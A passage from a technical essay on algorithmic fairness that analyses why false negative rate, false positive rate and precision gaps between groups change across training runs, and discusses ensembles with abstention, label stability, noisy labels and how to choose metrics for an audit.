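Even many label changes don't change the gap if they go in both directions and cancel out. Dai and colleagues prove that, in the large set of models they consider, label changes become independent of one another as the dataset grows. Randomly chosen models from this set should therefore have almost the same gap on a large dataset. On Heritage Health, picking models at random did little to narrow the gap, but picking among logistic regressions worked better. Dai and colleagues leave this difference for future work, but a likely explanation is that a logistic regression has few parameters, so changing one moves many people's scores together.

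Jordan's finding that fully trained image networks make nearly independent errors also suggests that most changes between runs cancel out. But overall accuracy can hide a shift between error types, because fewer misses can offset more false alarms. Training settings also affect how much runs vary. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value, the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 percentage points, but his estimate of the variance in accuracy on the underlying population increased fivefold.

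A gap can also stay the same when both groups shift. Suppose a share f of a group moves from a negative to a positive prediction, and half of those changes are correct. If the group's base rate is π, its FNR falls by f/(2π) and its FPR rises by f/(2(1 − π)). The FNR gap is unchanged if f/π is equal in both groups, and the FPR gap is unchanged if f/(1 − π) is equal. Both gaps can stay the same only if the base rates are equal.

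In the 10,000-person example, the 80 new positive labels are 4% of group B. If 6% of group A moved the same way, FNR would fall by 10 points in both groups and the FNR gap would stay at 10 points. But the FPR gap would go from zero to −1.8 points, because group A would gain more false positives relative to its negatives.

The formula also shows why a group with more unstable labels can have a more stable FNR. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work in which predictions varied most near decision boundaries and for people from minority groups. In Dai and colleagues' data, women were closer to the boundary on German Credit, as were people over 60 on Heritage Health, but men were closer on Adult. This fits the random forests that Cooper and colleagues trained on Adult, which gave unstable labels to 28% of men and 11% of women.

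Suppose a tenth of these unstable labels became positive in each group, and half of these new positives were correct. FNR would fall by about 5 points for women and 4.5 for men, even though the share of men whose label changed would be two and a half times as large. Women's base rate is only 11%, so each changed label has a larger effect on their FNR. FPR would rise by 0.6 points for women and 2 points for men, so the FPR gap would change more than the FNR gap.

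## When precision is stable and when it is not

In the last section's first example, a retrained model labelled 80 more members of group B positive. The group's FNR fell by 10 points, but its precision fell only from 60% to 58.3%. How much precision changes depends on how many people the classifier already labels positive, and on how often those labels are right compared with the new ones.

### How precision responds to borderline cases

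Suppose a classifier labels L members of a group positive, with precision v. A new model labels m more of them positive, and a share q of these m people are truly positive. Precision becomes (vL + qm)/(L + m), so it changes by

(q − v) × m/(L + m).

For group B, precision changes by (0.5 − 0.6) × 80/480, or −1.7 points. The first factor is small because the new positive labels are right almost as often as the old ones. The second is small because 400 people already had a positive label. Precision's numerator rises from 240 to 280, and its denominator rises from 400 to 480. The denominator of FNR stays at 400, so 40 fewer misses lower FNR by 10 points.

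If group A's labels stay the same, the precision gap widens from −15 to −16.7 points while the FNR gap shrinks from +10 points to zero.

With calibrated scores, a group's precision v is the average score of the people above the threshold, and q is about equal to the threshold, so v − q is about how far those people score above the threshold on average. Precision is steady when most of them score just above it. Precision is less steady when the classifier separates the classes well, because more of them score far above it.

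Precision also stops being stable when a new model moves positive labels from some cases to others instead of adding them. If 40 of group B's true positives lose their label and 40 more negatives gain one, L stays at 400, precision falls by 10 points, and FNR rises by the same amount. The two COMPAS forests from the same split differed in this way, and their precision gap changed more than either error-rate gap.

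### A cautious classifier

Suppose a more cautious classifier labels only 100 members of group B positive, 95 of them correctly. A retrained version adds the same 80 positive labels as before, half of them correct.

| Group B | First classifier | With 80 more labels | Cautious classifier | With 80 more labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive | 400 | 480 | 100 | 180 |
| – correctly (TP) | 240 | 280 | 95 | 135 |
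| Accuracy | 84% | 84% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Precision | 60% | 58.3% | 95% | 75% |
| FNR | 40% | 30% | 76.3% | 66.3% |
| FPR | 10% | 12.5% | 0.3% | 2.8% |

The error rates change by the same amounts in both cases, and accuracy doesn't change in either. But the cautious classifier's precision falls by 20 points while its FNR falls by 10, so an auditor couldn't rely on precision to be the stable measure here.

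The large drop in precision requires a group of confident labels and a separate group of people near the threshold whose labels are much less certain. High precision alone doesn't cause it. If the cautious classifier used a threshold of 90% and its scores were calibrated, about 72 of the 80 new labels would be correct. Precision would then fall by only 2 points, to 93%, while FNR fell by 18 points.

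### What a fixed precision leaves open

An identity from Chouldechova shows how precision constrains the error rates. A group's false positives equal its true positives times (1 − v)/v. Its true positives are a share 1 − FNR of its positives, and it has p/(1 − p) positives for every negative, where p is the base rate. Dividing the false positives by the number of negatives therefore gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − v)/v] × (1 − FNR).

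For group B, the false positive rate is 0.25 × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 10% before retraining and 0.25 × (0.417/0.583) × 0.7 = 12.5% after. Both rates match the counts.

If group B's precision stayed at exactly 60%, the identity would reduce to FPR = TPR/6. A model with an FNR of 70% and an FPR of 5% satisfies this, and so does one with an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 15%. Both error rates can therefore change a lot while precision stays the same, provided that FPR rises when FNR falls.

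Equal accuracy adds a second condition. Together, a group's accuracy and precision determine both of its error rates, unless precision is exactly 50%. For precision above 50%,

TPR = (1 − error rate/base rate) × v/(2v − 1).

The table applies this to group B at an accuracy of 84%.

| Precision | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 19% | 15.4% |
| 60% | 40% | 10.0% |
| 65% | 57% | 5.8% |
| 75% | 70% | 2.5% |
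| 90% | 78% | 0.6% |

A group's error rates can't change if its accuracy and precision are both exactly constant, but they can change a lot if precision is not far above 50% and changes slightly. Between the first two rows, precision differs by 3 points and FNR by 21. Between the last two, precision differs by 15 points and FNR by only 8. For this group, FNR changes faster than precision when precision is below about 72%, and more slowly above that. FPR changes faster than precision only when precision is below about 61%.

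These limits apply to accuracy and precision within one group. Overall accuracy and precision are only two numbers, so they constrain the four error rates of two groups much less.

### Equal precision and equal error rates

The identity also shows why predictive parity conflicts with equalized odds. Dividing both sides by TPR gives

FPR/TPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − v)/v].

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, and the classifier makes some false positives, then FPR/TPR differs between the groups, so FPR and TPR can't both be equal. Chouldechova found that COMPAS had roughly equal precision for Black and white defendants at every cutoff of 4 or higher on its ten-point scale. The base rates were 51% and 39%, so exactly equal precision would make FPR/TPR 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. ProPublica used a cutoff of 4. Some of its critics preferred 7, but the error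 rates were clearly unequal there too.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes a hypothetical mortgage classifier that satisfies equalized odds perfectly but has different precision for each group. In both groups, it gives a positive label to 30% of the people who repay on time and 30% of those who don't. Because a third of the experienced workers repay on time but only a tenth of the young workers do, precision is 33% for experienced workers (600 of 1,800 positive labels) and 10% for young workers (60 of 600).

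This conflict explains why a gap exists, but not why it changes between runs. Base rates on a fixed test set don't change, so a gap that unequal base rates make unavoidable could be large yet stay the same in every run. The variation between runs must have another cause, such as models classifying borderline cases differently.

### Why training favours calibration

Precision might be steadier because of what training optimises. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that ordinary training, with no fairness constraint, tends to produce scores that are calibrated within each group. They define a group's *calibration gap* as the average distance between a member's score and the share of truly positive people among group members with that score. For squared error, they show that

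calibration gap ≤ 2 × √(excess loss / the group's share of the population).

The excess loss is the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible score, which uses all the features and group membership. The bound for log loss has the same form with a different constant.

If 40% of the group members who score 0.3 are positive, the model is miscalibrated for them, and raising their scores to 0.4 would lower the loss. A model with almost the lowest possible loss therefore can't have many such errors left. But a small group contributes little to the loss, so the limit on its miscalibration is looser. With an excess loss of 0.0001, the calibration gap is at most 4.5 points for a group that makes up 20% of the population, and at most 20 points for one that makes up 1%.

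There is no similar guarantee for equalized odds. To study it, Liu and colleagues compared average scores instead of labels. Their *separation gap* measures how far each group's average score is from the overall average, among the truly positive and among the truly negative. For squared error, they proved that

separation gap ≥ noise × spread of base rates − 2 × √(excess loss).

The noise is the share of the outcome's variance that the features and group membership can't explain, and the spread is the average distance of the groups' base rates from the overall rate. As the loss approaches its minimum, the calibration gap approaches zero but the separation gap does not. The separation gap's guaranteed minimum can be small, though. In the 10,000-person example the spread is 3.2 points, so if half the variance were unexplained, the separation gap would be at least 1.6 points.

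In experiments on the Adult dataset, logistic regressions were trained on ten random training sets of each size. A measure closely related to the calibration gap shrank as the training sets grew, and for race it approached zero. The separation gap did not shrink. Leaving sex and race out of the features made calibration only slightly worse.

The theorem describes where the two gaps settle, with the separation gap at some larger value and the other near zero. It doesn't show that precision should vary less between runs than error rates do. By the same kind of inequality, a low loss also keeps the separation gap close to that of the best possible score, so both gaps should become steadier as training improves.

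The difference between runs appears only when a threshold turns scores into labels. In the earlier model of borderline cases, shifting group B's scores by 2 points near the threshold lowered FNR by 4.9 points. The same shift lowers precision by 1 point, according to the formula for m new labels. Two runs can therefore both be calibrated to within 2 points and still differ noticeably in FNR.

Liu and colleagues also give three conditions for the theorem: the type of model must be flexible enough, there must be enough training data, and the features must approximately reveal group membership. Otherwise the excess loss may stay large, making the bound too loose to be informative. Their experiments used logistic regression on tables of personal records, a very different setting from fine-tuning a language model on a few thousand posts.

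### Calibrated scores with unequal precision

Precision at a threshold can differ between groups even when scores are perfectly calibrated in each group. Suppose half of the people the model labels positive in group A have a score of 0.6 and half have a score of 0.9, while everyone it labels positive in group B has a score of 0.6. If the scores are calibrated, precision is 75% in group A and 60% in group B. The 10,000-person example has the same precision values, so its 15-point gap is compatible with perfect calibration.

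A score can be equally calibrated across groups and still fail predictive parity, which requires equal precision across groups after thresholding, because the distribution of scores can differ between groups. Calibration and predictive parity coincide only in simple cases, such as a score with just two values. The first version of Chouldechova's paper, from October 2016, stated that equal calibration implies equal precision after thresholding, but the February 2017 version corrected this.

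In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score is calibrated by construction and the two groups' base rates are 50% and 30%. With a threshold of 0.50 for both groups, precision is fairly similar but the error rates are not. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 nearly equalises the error rates, but the second group's precision, calculated from the identity, is then about 54%.

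| | First group | Second group, threshold 0.50 | Second group, threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 73.1% | 68.5% | about 54% |
| FPR | 26.7% | 9.3% | 26.9% |
| FNR | 28.2% | 52.6% | 26.6% |

Moving the threshold this far is a much bigger change than retraining usually causes. It lowers precision by about 14 points and FNR by 26, and raises FPR by 18. Precision changes the least of the three, but it is not stable.

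### Gender gaps in predicted occupations

In some experiments, the order was reversed. Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, fine-tuned a small language model, DistilBERT, to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from a short biography. They drew 50 samples at each of four sizes (10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies), trained on 70% of each sample and tested on the rest. They measured the gaps between women and men in TPR, in precision and in the share of people assigned to an occupation (the demographic parity gap).

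All three gaps varied more in smaller samples, and some changed sign. The demographic parity gap was the steadiest, with a reported variance of about 0.01. The next two figures, 0.1 and 0.2, are labelled "GP and PP", which stand for demographic parity and precision. "GP" must be a slip for TPR, because the text has just given the figure for demographic parity. On this reading, the precision gap varied more than the TPR gap. Jourdan's (2024) doctoral thesis, *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, repeats the passage with the same labels.

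The figures are probably standard deviations, not variances. In the smallest samples, the models labelled 41 of 3,000 people in the test set as surgeons. Even if all 41 were the same sex, the demographic parity gap would be only about 3 points, so its standard deviation couldn't be 10 points, as a variance of 0.01 would imply.

Expressed as standard deviations, the figures for TPR and precision are close to what sampling noise alone would produce. About 103 people in such a test set were surgeons, and about 15 of them were women. The models correctly labelled 30 of the 103, a TPR of 29%, which gives the TPR gap a standard error of about 13 points. If women were also 15% of the 41 people labelled as surgeons, the precision gap would have a standard error of about 20 points. These estimates are rough and assume that the published figures describe surgeons in the smallest samples, but they match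 those figures in showing more variation in the precision gap than in the TPR gap.

The explanation in Jourdan's thesis is that TPR and precision count only true positives, while demographic parity counts everyone with the label. But that would make TPR and precision equally unstable. Their denominators explain the difference better, because TPR divides by the 103 real surgeons and precision by the 41 predicted ones. As noted earlier, the two gaps have equal sampling margins only when these numbers are similar. They were closer in the largest samples, at about 1,240 real and 903 predicted surgeons, so precision's disadvantage should have been smaller there.

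Because each sample had its own test set, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the variation came from retraining. A second result fits the borderline-case explanation. When Jourdan and colleagues removed names and gendered words from the biographies, the models labelled more women as surgeons and physicians. The TPR gap moved in women's favour and the precision gap in men's, as we would expect if the additional labels were less certain than the old ones.

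### A method that equalises error rates

*Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) compared algorithms for making classifiers fairer. Each algorithm was run ten times on the Adult dataset, each time training on a different random two-thirds of the data and testing on the rest. Most algorithms gave stable results on every measure. One had highly variable precision and F1 but was stable on the other metrics, which included accuracy, TPR and the gaps in error rates. The paper calls this algorithm "Harden", evidently a misprint for Hardt and colleagues' method, which changes a trained classifier's output labels to satisfy equalized odds.

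The result is plausible because this method controls the error rates directly but does not constrain precision. Islam and colleagues also observe that algorithms can vary slightly more on metrics they don't target. In a separate test on Adult, the same method had an average precision of 58% and an average TPR of 45%. At those rates, small changes in false positives can make precision look unstable. About a quarter of the people in Adult are high earners, so a rise of 1 point in overall FPR would lower precision by about 2 points.

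The finding shows that precision can be less stable than error rates, but it comes from one algorithm among many, on one dataset. It also concerns overall precision, so we can't tell from it whether the precision gap between groups was unstable.

### Errors in the true labels

So far we have assumed that the test set correctly records who is positive. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on 14 datasets and calculated how large each gap could truly be, at different levels of error, if some of these records were wrong or the data left out part of the population. On average, predictive parity (equal precision across groups) was less robust to these errors than parity in FPR or FNR.

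Group B shows why. Suppose 100 of its 2,000 records are wrong, but we don't know which. The true rates could then lie anywhere in these ranges:

| Group B | Measured | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60% | 35% | 85% |
| FNR | 40% | 20% | 53% |
| FPR | 10% | 4% | 15% |

Precision has the widest range because all 100 errors could be among the 400 people with a positive label. Each error would then move precision by 0.25 percentage points, since the denominator stays at 400. The denominators of FNR and FPR, however, change when a record changes.

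Realistic errors in the recorded outcomes can bias precision without affecting FNR. In COMPAS, some people reoffend without being arrested. Fawkes and colleagues prove that the measured FNR is exactly right if all errors are of this kind and, within each group, a reoffender's chance of escaping arrest is unrelated to the classifier's label. Suppose group B has 500 actual positives and the records miss 100 of them. The classifier labels 60% of these 100 people positive, the same share as for the recorded positives. The true FNR is (160 + 40)/500 = 40%, which matches the measured FNR, but the true precision is (240 + 60)/400 = 75%, compared with a measured 60%.

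These results are about wrong records, so they can't show that precision varies more between training runs. The ranges are also worst cases, and the order differs between datasets. Predictive parity stood out as fragile on Adult and COMPAS, but on German Credit and several education datasets it was among the least fragile measures, and parity in FNR was among the most fragile.

### Conditions for steadier precision

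For a shift of m borderline cases, we can compare the formulas directly. With P truly positive and N truly negative people in the group, precision changes less than FNR if

|q − v| / q < (L + m)/P,

and less than FPR if

|q − v| / (1 − q) < (L + m)/N.

Precision is therefore the steadier measure when runs differ mainly by such a shift, new positive labels are correct about as often as existing ones, and the classifier labels enough people positive. Precision is less likely to be steadier than FPR when most people are truly negative, because FPR then has a large denominator and changes less with each additional false positive.

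In the first example, group B meets both conditions, but group A meets only the first condition. If the classifier labeled 320 more members of group A (4%) positive, half of them correctly, the group's FNR would fall by 6.7 points and its precision by 3.1, while its FPR would rise by 2.9. The cautious classifier for group B meets neither condition.

Even when precision is steady within each group, the precision gap may not be the steadiest gap, because changes in the two groups can offset each other. If 4% of each group gained a positive label in this way, the FNR gap would move by 3.3 points, the precision gap by 1.5 and the FPR gap by 0.4.

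## Does a gap that changes between runs count as unfairness?

Suppose a training procedure yields a model with a false negative rate gap of +10 points between two groups in one run and −10 in the next. Each model treats the groups unequally, but the procedure favours neither group. Cooper and colleagues argue that researchers should judge the procedure rather than individual models, and that much of the unfairness reported in the literature then disappears.

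### The argument from the average model

Their argument has four steps:

1. A single trained model is an arbitrary draw. Another sample of training data would have produced another model, with different labels for many people and different error rates for the groups.
2. Researchers should therefore judge fairness over all the models a procedure can produce, not over one model or a handful.
3. Averaged over those models, error rates on most benchmark datasets are nearly equal across groups, even without any method for reducing gaps.
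4. Much of the unfairness in earlier studies is therefore variance, meaning chance differences between models.

Cooper and colleagues criticize a common research practice in which a team trains a few models on a benchmark, finds a gap, and shows that its new method shrinks the gap. If the first gap was large by chance, a retrained model would probably have a smaller one even if the method did nothing. They conclude that such methods are often unnecessary on these benchmarks. They still regard reliable gaps as a concern, and they name Adult as one of two exceptions to their finding.

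### Voting, with the option to abstain

As a remedy, they train 101 models on bootstrapped data and deploy the majority vote, but a person gets a label only if that person's self-consistency is at least 0.75. Some other process has to decide the remaining cases. Without the option to withhold a label, a vote of 51 to 50 would settle a case, even though two more models could reverse it.

The table shows what this did to random forests on Adult, with FPR and FNR recalculated from the published shares of each group.

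| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Left without a label by the vote | 11% | 28% |
| Error rate, single forests | 9.0% | 21.2% |
| Error rate, vote | 4.2% | 10.7% |
| FPR, single forests | 4% | 14% |
| FPR, vote | 1% | 4% |
| FNR, single forests | 46% | 37% |
| FNR, vote | 46% | 29% |

Errors fell by half in both groups, partly because the vote left the hardest cases unlabelled. The error rate on those cases would have been close to 40%.

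Cooper and colleagues report that the gap in false negatives, measured as a share of everyone in each group, fell from 6.3 to 4.1 points, with men worse off. Among high earners who received a label, women were worse off, and the gap in false negative rates grew from 10 to 17 points.

That growth should also be interpreted with care, because the vote changed which people the error rates are calculated over. Of every 100 high-earning women, it labelled about 32 correctly, missed 27 and left 41 without a label. The figures for men were 42, 17 and 41. The vote reduced the errors, but high-earning women were still 10 percentage points less likely than high-earning men to get the correct label, the same difference as with single forests.

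A milder version is the vote among combinations of 51 models that widened the random forests' gaps on COMPAS. On Adult, it left only 2% of women and 5% of men unlabelled. Error rates were higher than with the strict version (6.6% and 17.3%), and the FNR gap stayed at 10 points.

On COMPAS, the strict version of abstention left more than half of defendants without a label, with both random forests and decision trees. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that this is unacceptable in some applications. They defend abstaining more often for one group as arguably better than deciding those cases arbitrarily, and they rarely saw large differences in abstention rates between groups outside the Adult dataset.

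Arif Khan and colleagues object that abstaining only shifts the arbitrariness, because it may leave one group without a decision more often than another. The outcome also depends on who decides the remaining cases. If human reviewers miss more high-earning women than men among the 41%, the gap in the whole system grows, and measuring the models alone would not reveal it.

### One model makes the decisions

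The step from "models are arbitrary draws" to "judge the average" is the weakest part of the argument, because an organisation usually deploys one model, and that model's errors affect people. In the 10,000-person example, an FNR of 40% means the classifier misses 160 of group B's positives. Another run might have missed only 80, but that doesn't help the people the deployed model missed.

Averaging signed gaps across runs hides how unequal each model is. Gaps of +10 and −10 points average to zero, even though both models are unequal. The average absolute gap, which is 10 points here, is the better estimate of how unequal the deployed model is likely to be.

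A gap that arises by chance becomes a concern when one model decides every case, because the same group then bears the extra errors throughout. This holds even on the view, which Arif Khan and colleagues adopt from Creel and Hellman (2022), that arbitrariness is morally troubling only when it is systematic. A defender could compare the procedure to a coin toss, which is fair even though somebody loses. That comparison would work better if many organisations each trained their own model, because a group's bad luck with one would tend to offset its good luck with another.

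The average gap across runs is still the right measure for a claim about a dataset or an algorithm. A study that attributes a gap to the COMPAS data, or the removal of a gap to a particular method, needs many runs.

### How close to fair the averages are

The claim that most benchmarks are close to fair is based on shares of whole groups, not on FPR and FNR. On COMPAS, the corrected group averages differ by about 6.5 to 9 points in FPR and 10 to 16 points in FNR, depending on the model type. The same correction gives mixed results on the newer and larger datasets. The table covers random forests, and all gaps are in percentage points.

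| Task and groups compared | False positives, share of group | FPR gap | False negatives, share of group | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment in California, women − men | +6.0 | +8 | −1.2 | 0 |
| New York mortgages, Hispanic − non-Hispanic | +0.7 | −7 | +0.4 | +2 |
| Income in California, non-white − white | −0.6 | −4 | −0.7 | +4 |
| Income in California, women − men | +1.4 | −1 | −2.8 | +1 |
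| Public health insurance in California, non-white − white | +0.5 | +2 | +2.2 | +2 |
| Credit card default in Taiwan, women − men | −1.0 | −2 | −1.7 | +1 |

The last three rows support Cooper and colleagues because the gaps are at most about 2 points, and for income by sex the correction makes them smaller. The mortgage data are evidence against their view. In those data, a positive label means that the lender granted the loan, so a false positive is a wrongly predicted approval. The forests make this error for 42% of rejected non-Hispanic applicants and 35% of rejected Hispanic applicants. As a share of all applicants in each group, the error is more common among Hispanic applicants, by less than a point.

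"Close to fair on average" is therefore true of only some of these benchmarks. The exceptions include COMPAS and Adult, the two that researchers use most.

### An ensemble is also a model

Cooper and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that nobody deploys an average. They concede that no individual model may have the average gap, but an ensemble is a specific model that an organisation can deploy, and its gap hardly changes when someone rebuilds it. They prefer this to picking one good model from many, because they think that moves the arbitrary choice to the selection step.

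The reply answers the objection about deployment, but a majority vote doesn't reproduce the average error rate of single models. Suppose each of 100 uncertain positives in group A is caught in 55% of runs, and each of 100 in group B in 45%. A single model then catches 10 fewer in group B on average, while a majority vote over many runs catches all 100 in group A and none in group B. An ensemble that abstains when its models are this divided would leave all 200 unlabeled.

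A small average gap across runs doesn't guarantee a small gap in the ensemble, so the ensemble's gap has to be measured separately. In the New York mortgage data, the vote with abstention brought the FNR gap between the ethnic groups to about 1 point, but among the applicants it labelled, the FPR gap widened from −7 points to −18.

### Persistent gap and run-specific deviation

The dispute becomes clearer if we split the gap in each run into two parts:

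gap in run r = G + dᵣ.

G is the *persistent gap*, the mean of the signed gap over all runs. The *run-specific deviation* dᵣ is what chance adds in one run, and it averages zero. If s is its standard deviation, then

average squared gap = G² + s².

A procedure can therefore produce unequal models because G, s, or both are large. Cooper and colleagues in effect judge a procedure by G alone.

Which part of a gap counts as persistent depends on what changes between runs. If only the seed changes, the effect of any peculiarity in the training sample is present in every run and becomes part of G. If each run also draws new training data, that effect becomes part of the deviation. A gap can therefore persist across a hundred seeds and still be due to chance in the choice of training data. Runs evaluated on one fixed test set also share its sampling noise.

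The table shows three cases for the FNR gap (group B minus group A, in points), assuming the deviations are normally distributed.

| | G | s | Average absolute gap | Runs in which group B has the higher FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and steady | +10 | 1 | 10.0 | practically all |
| Near zero and volatile | 0 | 10 | 8.0 | 50% |
| Large and volatile | +10 | 10 | 11.7 | 84% |

A **large and steady** gap comes from something that every run shares, such as unequal base rates, features that predict less well for one group, or a threshold that suits one group better, so neither retraining nor voting will help. Logistic regression on Adult is close to this case. Few labels depended on the training sample, and the FNR was about 10 points higher for women than for men. After voting with abstention, the difference among labelled people was 11 points. Fixing the gap requires changing what the runs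 share, through better features or data for the disadvantaged group, a different threshold, or a constraint on the gap during training.

**If the average gap is near zero but the gap varies widely between runs**, chance in training decides which group does worse. The likely causes are few positives in one group, many borderline cases, or a model type that reacts strongly to its training sample. More training data from the small group should help, as should averaging many models, provided someone checks the ensemble's own gap. A fixed correction would do harm. If a developer sees a gap of +10 points in one run and permanently adjusts the procedure to lower group B's FNR by 10 points, later runs will have an average gap of −10 points. Decision trees trained on South German Credit may show this pattern, with average gaps of 3 points in FPR and less than 1 in FNR, but the test sets are so small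 that sampling noise could explain much of the variation.

**The gap may be large and volatile.** Group A would then appear to be the disadvantaged one in one run in six, and two teams could publish opposite findings about the same procedure. The random forests on COMPAS resemble this case. Their FPR gap averaged 9 points, but individual forests ranged from about zero to 23. It makes sense to reduce the variation first, because a correction fitted to a single run would correct for the wrong gap. The remaining gap then needs the same treatment as a steady one. Reducing the variation may also reveal a larger gap, as it did on COMPAS.

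In all three cases, the deployed model's gap is an inequality for the people the model labels, whatever caused it. Showing that the gap came from chance doesn't excuse it, but does rule out the claim that the training procedure reliably disadvantages that group, and it changes the remedy.

### Equal stability as a requirement

Two groups with equal error rates may still differ in how much their members' predicted labels depend on chance. Arif Khan and colleagues treat this as a separate fairness question, holding that predictions should not be systematically more stable for one group than for another.

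They trained 200 models of each type, each on a random 80% of the training data. They measured a person's *label stability* as the absolute difference between the number of positive and negative labels the person received, divided by 200. It is 1 if all models give the same label and 0 if they split evenly. They also compared the groups on the two sources of instability, inconsistent models and uncertain ones.

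When results were averaged over six model types, two of the seven datasets showed a clear disparity. On Bank, the telemarketing data, label stability was 0.17 lower for the disadvantaged group, which means the share of models agreeing with the majority label was about 8.5 percentage points lower on average. On a dataset of law students, the models' predictions were much less certain for the disadvantaged group.

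Arif Khan and colleagues propose using these measures when choosing a model. On the law school data, they required an accuracy of at least 90%, an FNR gap of at most 2 points, and differences of at most 0.02 in both sources of instability. Several models met the first two conditions, but only one met all the conditions.

Requiring equal stability can't replace requiring equal error rates, because a procedure that misses the same members of group B in every run is stable. With random forests on COMPAS, unstable labels were equally common in both groups, yet the average FPR gap was 9 points. A procedure can also achieve parity by making everyone's labels equally arbitrary. Equal stability is still useful as an additional requirement, because members of one group may get decisions that depend on chance while members of the other get predictable ones, and error rates don't measure that burden.

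### Stability when the population changes

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, September 2026) uses "stability" in another sense. It proposes calling a fixed model fair if its overall rates stay the same when the groups' shares of the population change.

For demographic parity, let r₀ and r₁ be the shares of the two groups that the model labels positive, and let π be the second group's share of the population. The overall share labelled positive is

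P(π) = r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀).

The overall share of positive labels is a straight line in π whose slope is the demographic parity gap, so the share stays constant only if the gap is zero. If the model labels 80% of one group and 40% of the other positive, the overall share falls from 80% to 40% as π goes from 0 to 1.

The TPR works the same way if π is the second group's share of the truly positive people and the makeup of each group stays the same. In the 10,000-person example, TPR is 70% in group A and 60% in group B, so the overall TPR is (70 − 10π)%. Group B now makes up 14% of the positives, which gives 68.6%. If it made up half, the same classifier would have a TPR of 65%. Taturyan and colleagues extend the approach to equalized odds and use it to train models whose fairness guarantee holds for any mix of groups.

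This gives a developer a practical reason to care about a gap, because the gap measures how much a model's overall performance depends on the mix of groups it is used on. But it doesn't settle whether variation between training runs is unfair. If a procedure yields a gap of exactly 10 points in every run, nothing varies between runs, yet the performance of every model still depends on that mix. And a deployed model with no gap is stable in this sense even if the next run would have produced a large one.

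### Corrections that make labels more arbitrary

A large, persistent gap should be corrected, but a correction can have a drawback that group error rates don't measure. For *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (2023), Long, Hsu and colleagues trained random forests to predict student performance, changing only the random seed. The forests had similar accuracy and similar gaps, and their predictions for individual students mostly matched. The researchers then corrected each forest with a method for reducing the gap in average odds.

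The gaps shrank as intended, and accuracy fell slightly. Predictions remained consistent across seeds for about half of the students, but for 20% they became comparable to a coin flip. Such methods are usually presented with a plot of accuracy against the gap, which would have shown the improvement but not the inconsistent predictions.

Long and colleagues show that constraining the gap can reduce agreement between models rather than increase it, even for a classifier that only sets a threshold on one feature. As an invented example, suppose accuracy is highest at a threshold of 50, where the gap is 10 points. The gap is zero if everyone gets a positive label or if nobody does, so moving the threshold in either direction can shrink it. If thresholds of 40 and 60 both bring the gap below 2 points and are equally accurate, the constraint replaces one best model with two. Everyone who scores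 between 40 and 60 then gets a label that depends on which of the two the training run finds.

Long and colleagues also recommend combining models. They prove that the probability of two ensembles disagreeing falls exponentially as the number of models in each increases, and they report that their method preserves accuracy and the reduced gap.

Fairness corrections don't always increase arbitrariness. Arif Khan and colleagues tested six correction methods on four datasets. Methods that alter the training data generally made predictions less certain, while methods that build a fairness constraint into training generally made them more certain. On the law school and student data, Hardt and colleagues' method for equalizing error rates widened the difference in stability between groups. Yet on each dataset, at least one combination of model type and correction gave stable predictions for both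 groups.

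## Choosing metrics and designing an audit

A developer who wants to correct a gap first has to decide which gap to measure. Some metrics are steady between runs because they don't measure the harm in question, so steadiness alone isn't enough reason to choose one over the FNR gap, even though the FNR gap often changes a lot between runs and takes many test cases to measure.

### Steadier measures

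Jourdan and colleagues recommend the demographic parity gap for small datasets because it varied least across their 200 occupation classifiers. It also requires no true labels, so a lender can compute it as soon as a model has made its decisions. The lender has to wait for borrowers to repay or default before computing an error rate. The accuracy gap requires true labels, but it uses every member of a group, so an auditor needs fewer people to measure it than to measure the FNR gap.

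Both measures can stay the same when error rates change a lot. Suppose a retrained model in the 10,000-person example labels 80 of group B's true positives negative and 80 of its true negatives positive. The model still labels 20% of group B positive, so the demographic parity gap stays at −8 points, but group B's FNR rises from 40% to 60% and the FNR gap grows from 10 points to 30. The accuracy gap would change in this case, because group B's accuracy falls to 76%. It would not change if an increase in false positives offset an equal decrease in false negatives.

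Demographic parity also makes an occupation classifier that misses most surgeons look fairer than one that makes no mistakes. If half of the people in the smallest test sets were women, a perfect classifier would label 1.0% of women and 5.9% of men as surgeons, a demographic parity gap of almost 5 points. The actual models labelled so few people as surgeons that their gap could not exceed 3 points.

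Switching metrics doesn't solve the problem of small groups either. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) shows that small samples bias measures of disparate impact (the share of one group labelled positive divided by the other group's share), equalized odds and predictive parity. In a group with three positives, for example, the FNR can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, whatever the model's true rate. Jourdan and colleagues advise using the main metrics together and training enough models to estimate their variance.

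### Who bears each error

The choice should start from the people whom an error hurts.

The false positive rate matters most when a positive label brings suspicion or a penalty. If police search a face database for a suspect and the software returns someone else, that person may face questioning or arrest. The gap in false positive rates between groups shows whether innocent people in one group are more likely to be wrongly matched than those in another.

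The false negative rate matters most when a positive label brings help. In one of the tasks that Zhang and Chu audited, a model flags the 10% of hospital patients with the highest predicted risk of readmission, as a hospital might do to offer extra support after discharge. Patients who will be readmitted but score below the cut-off would miss that support. The gap in false negative rates shows whether this happens more often in one group.

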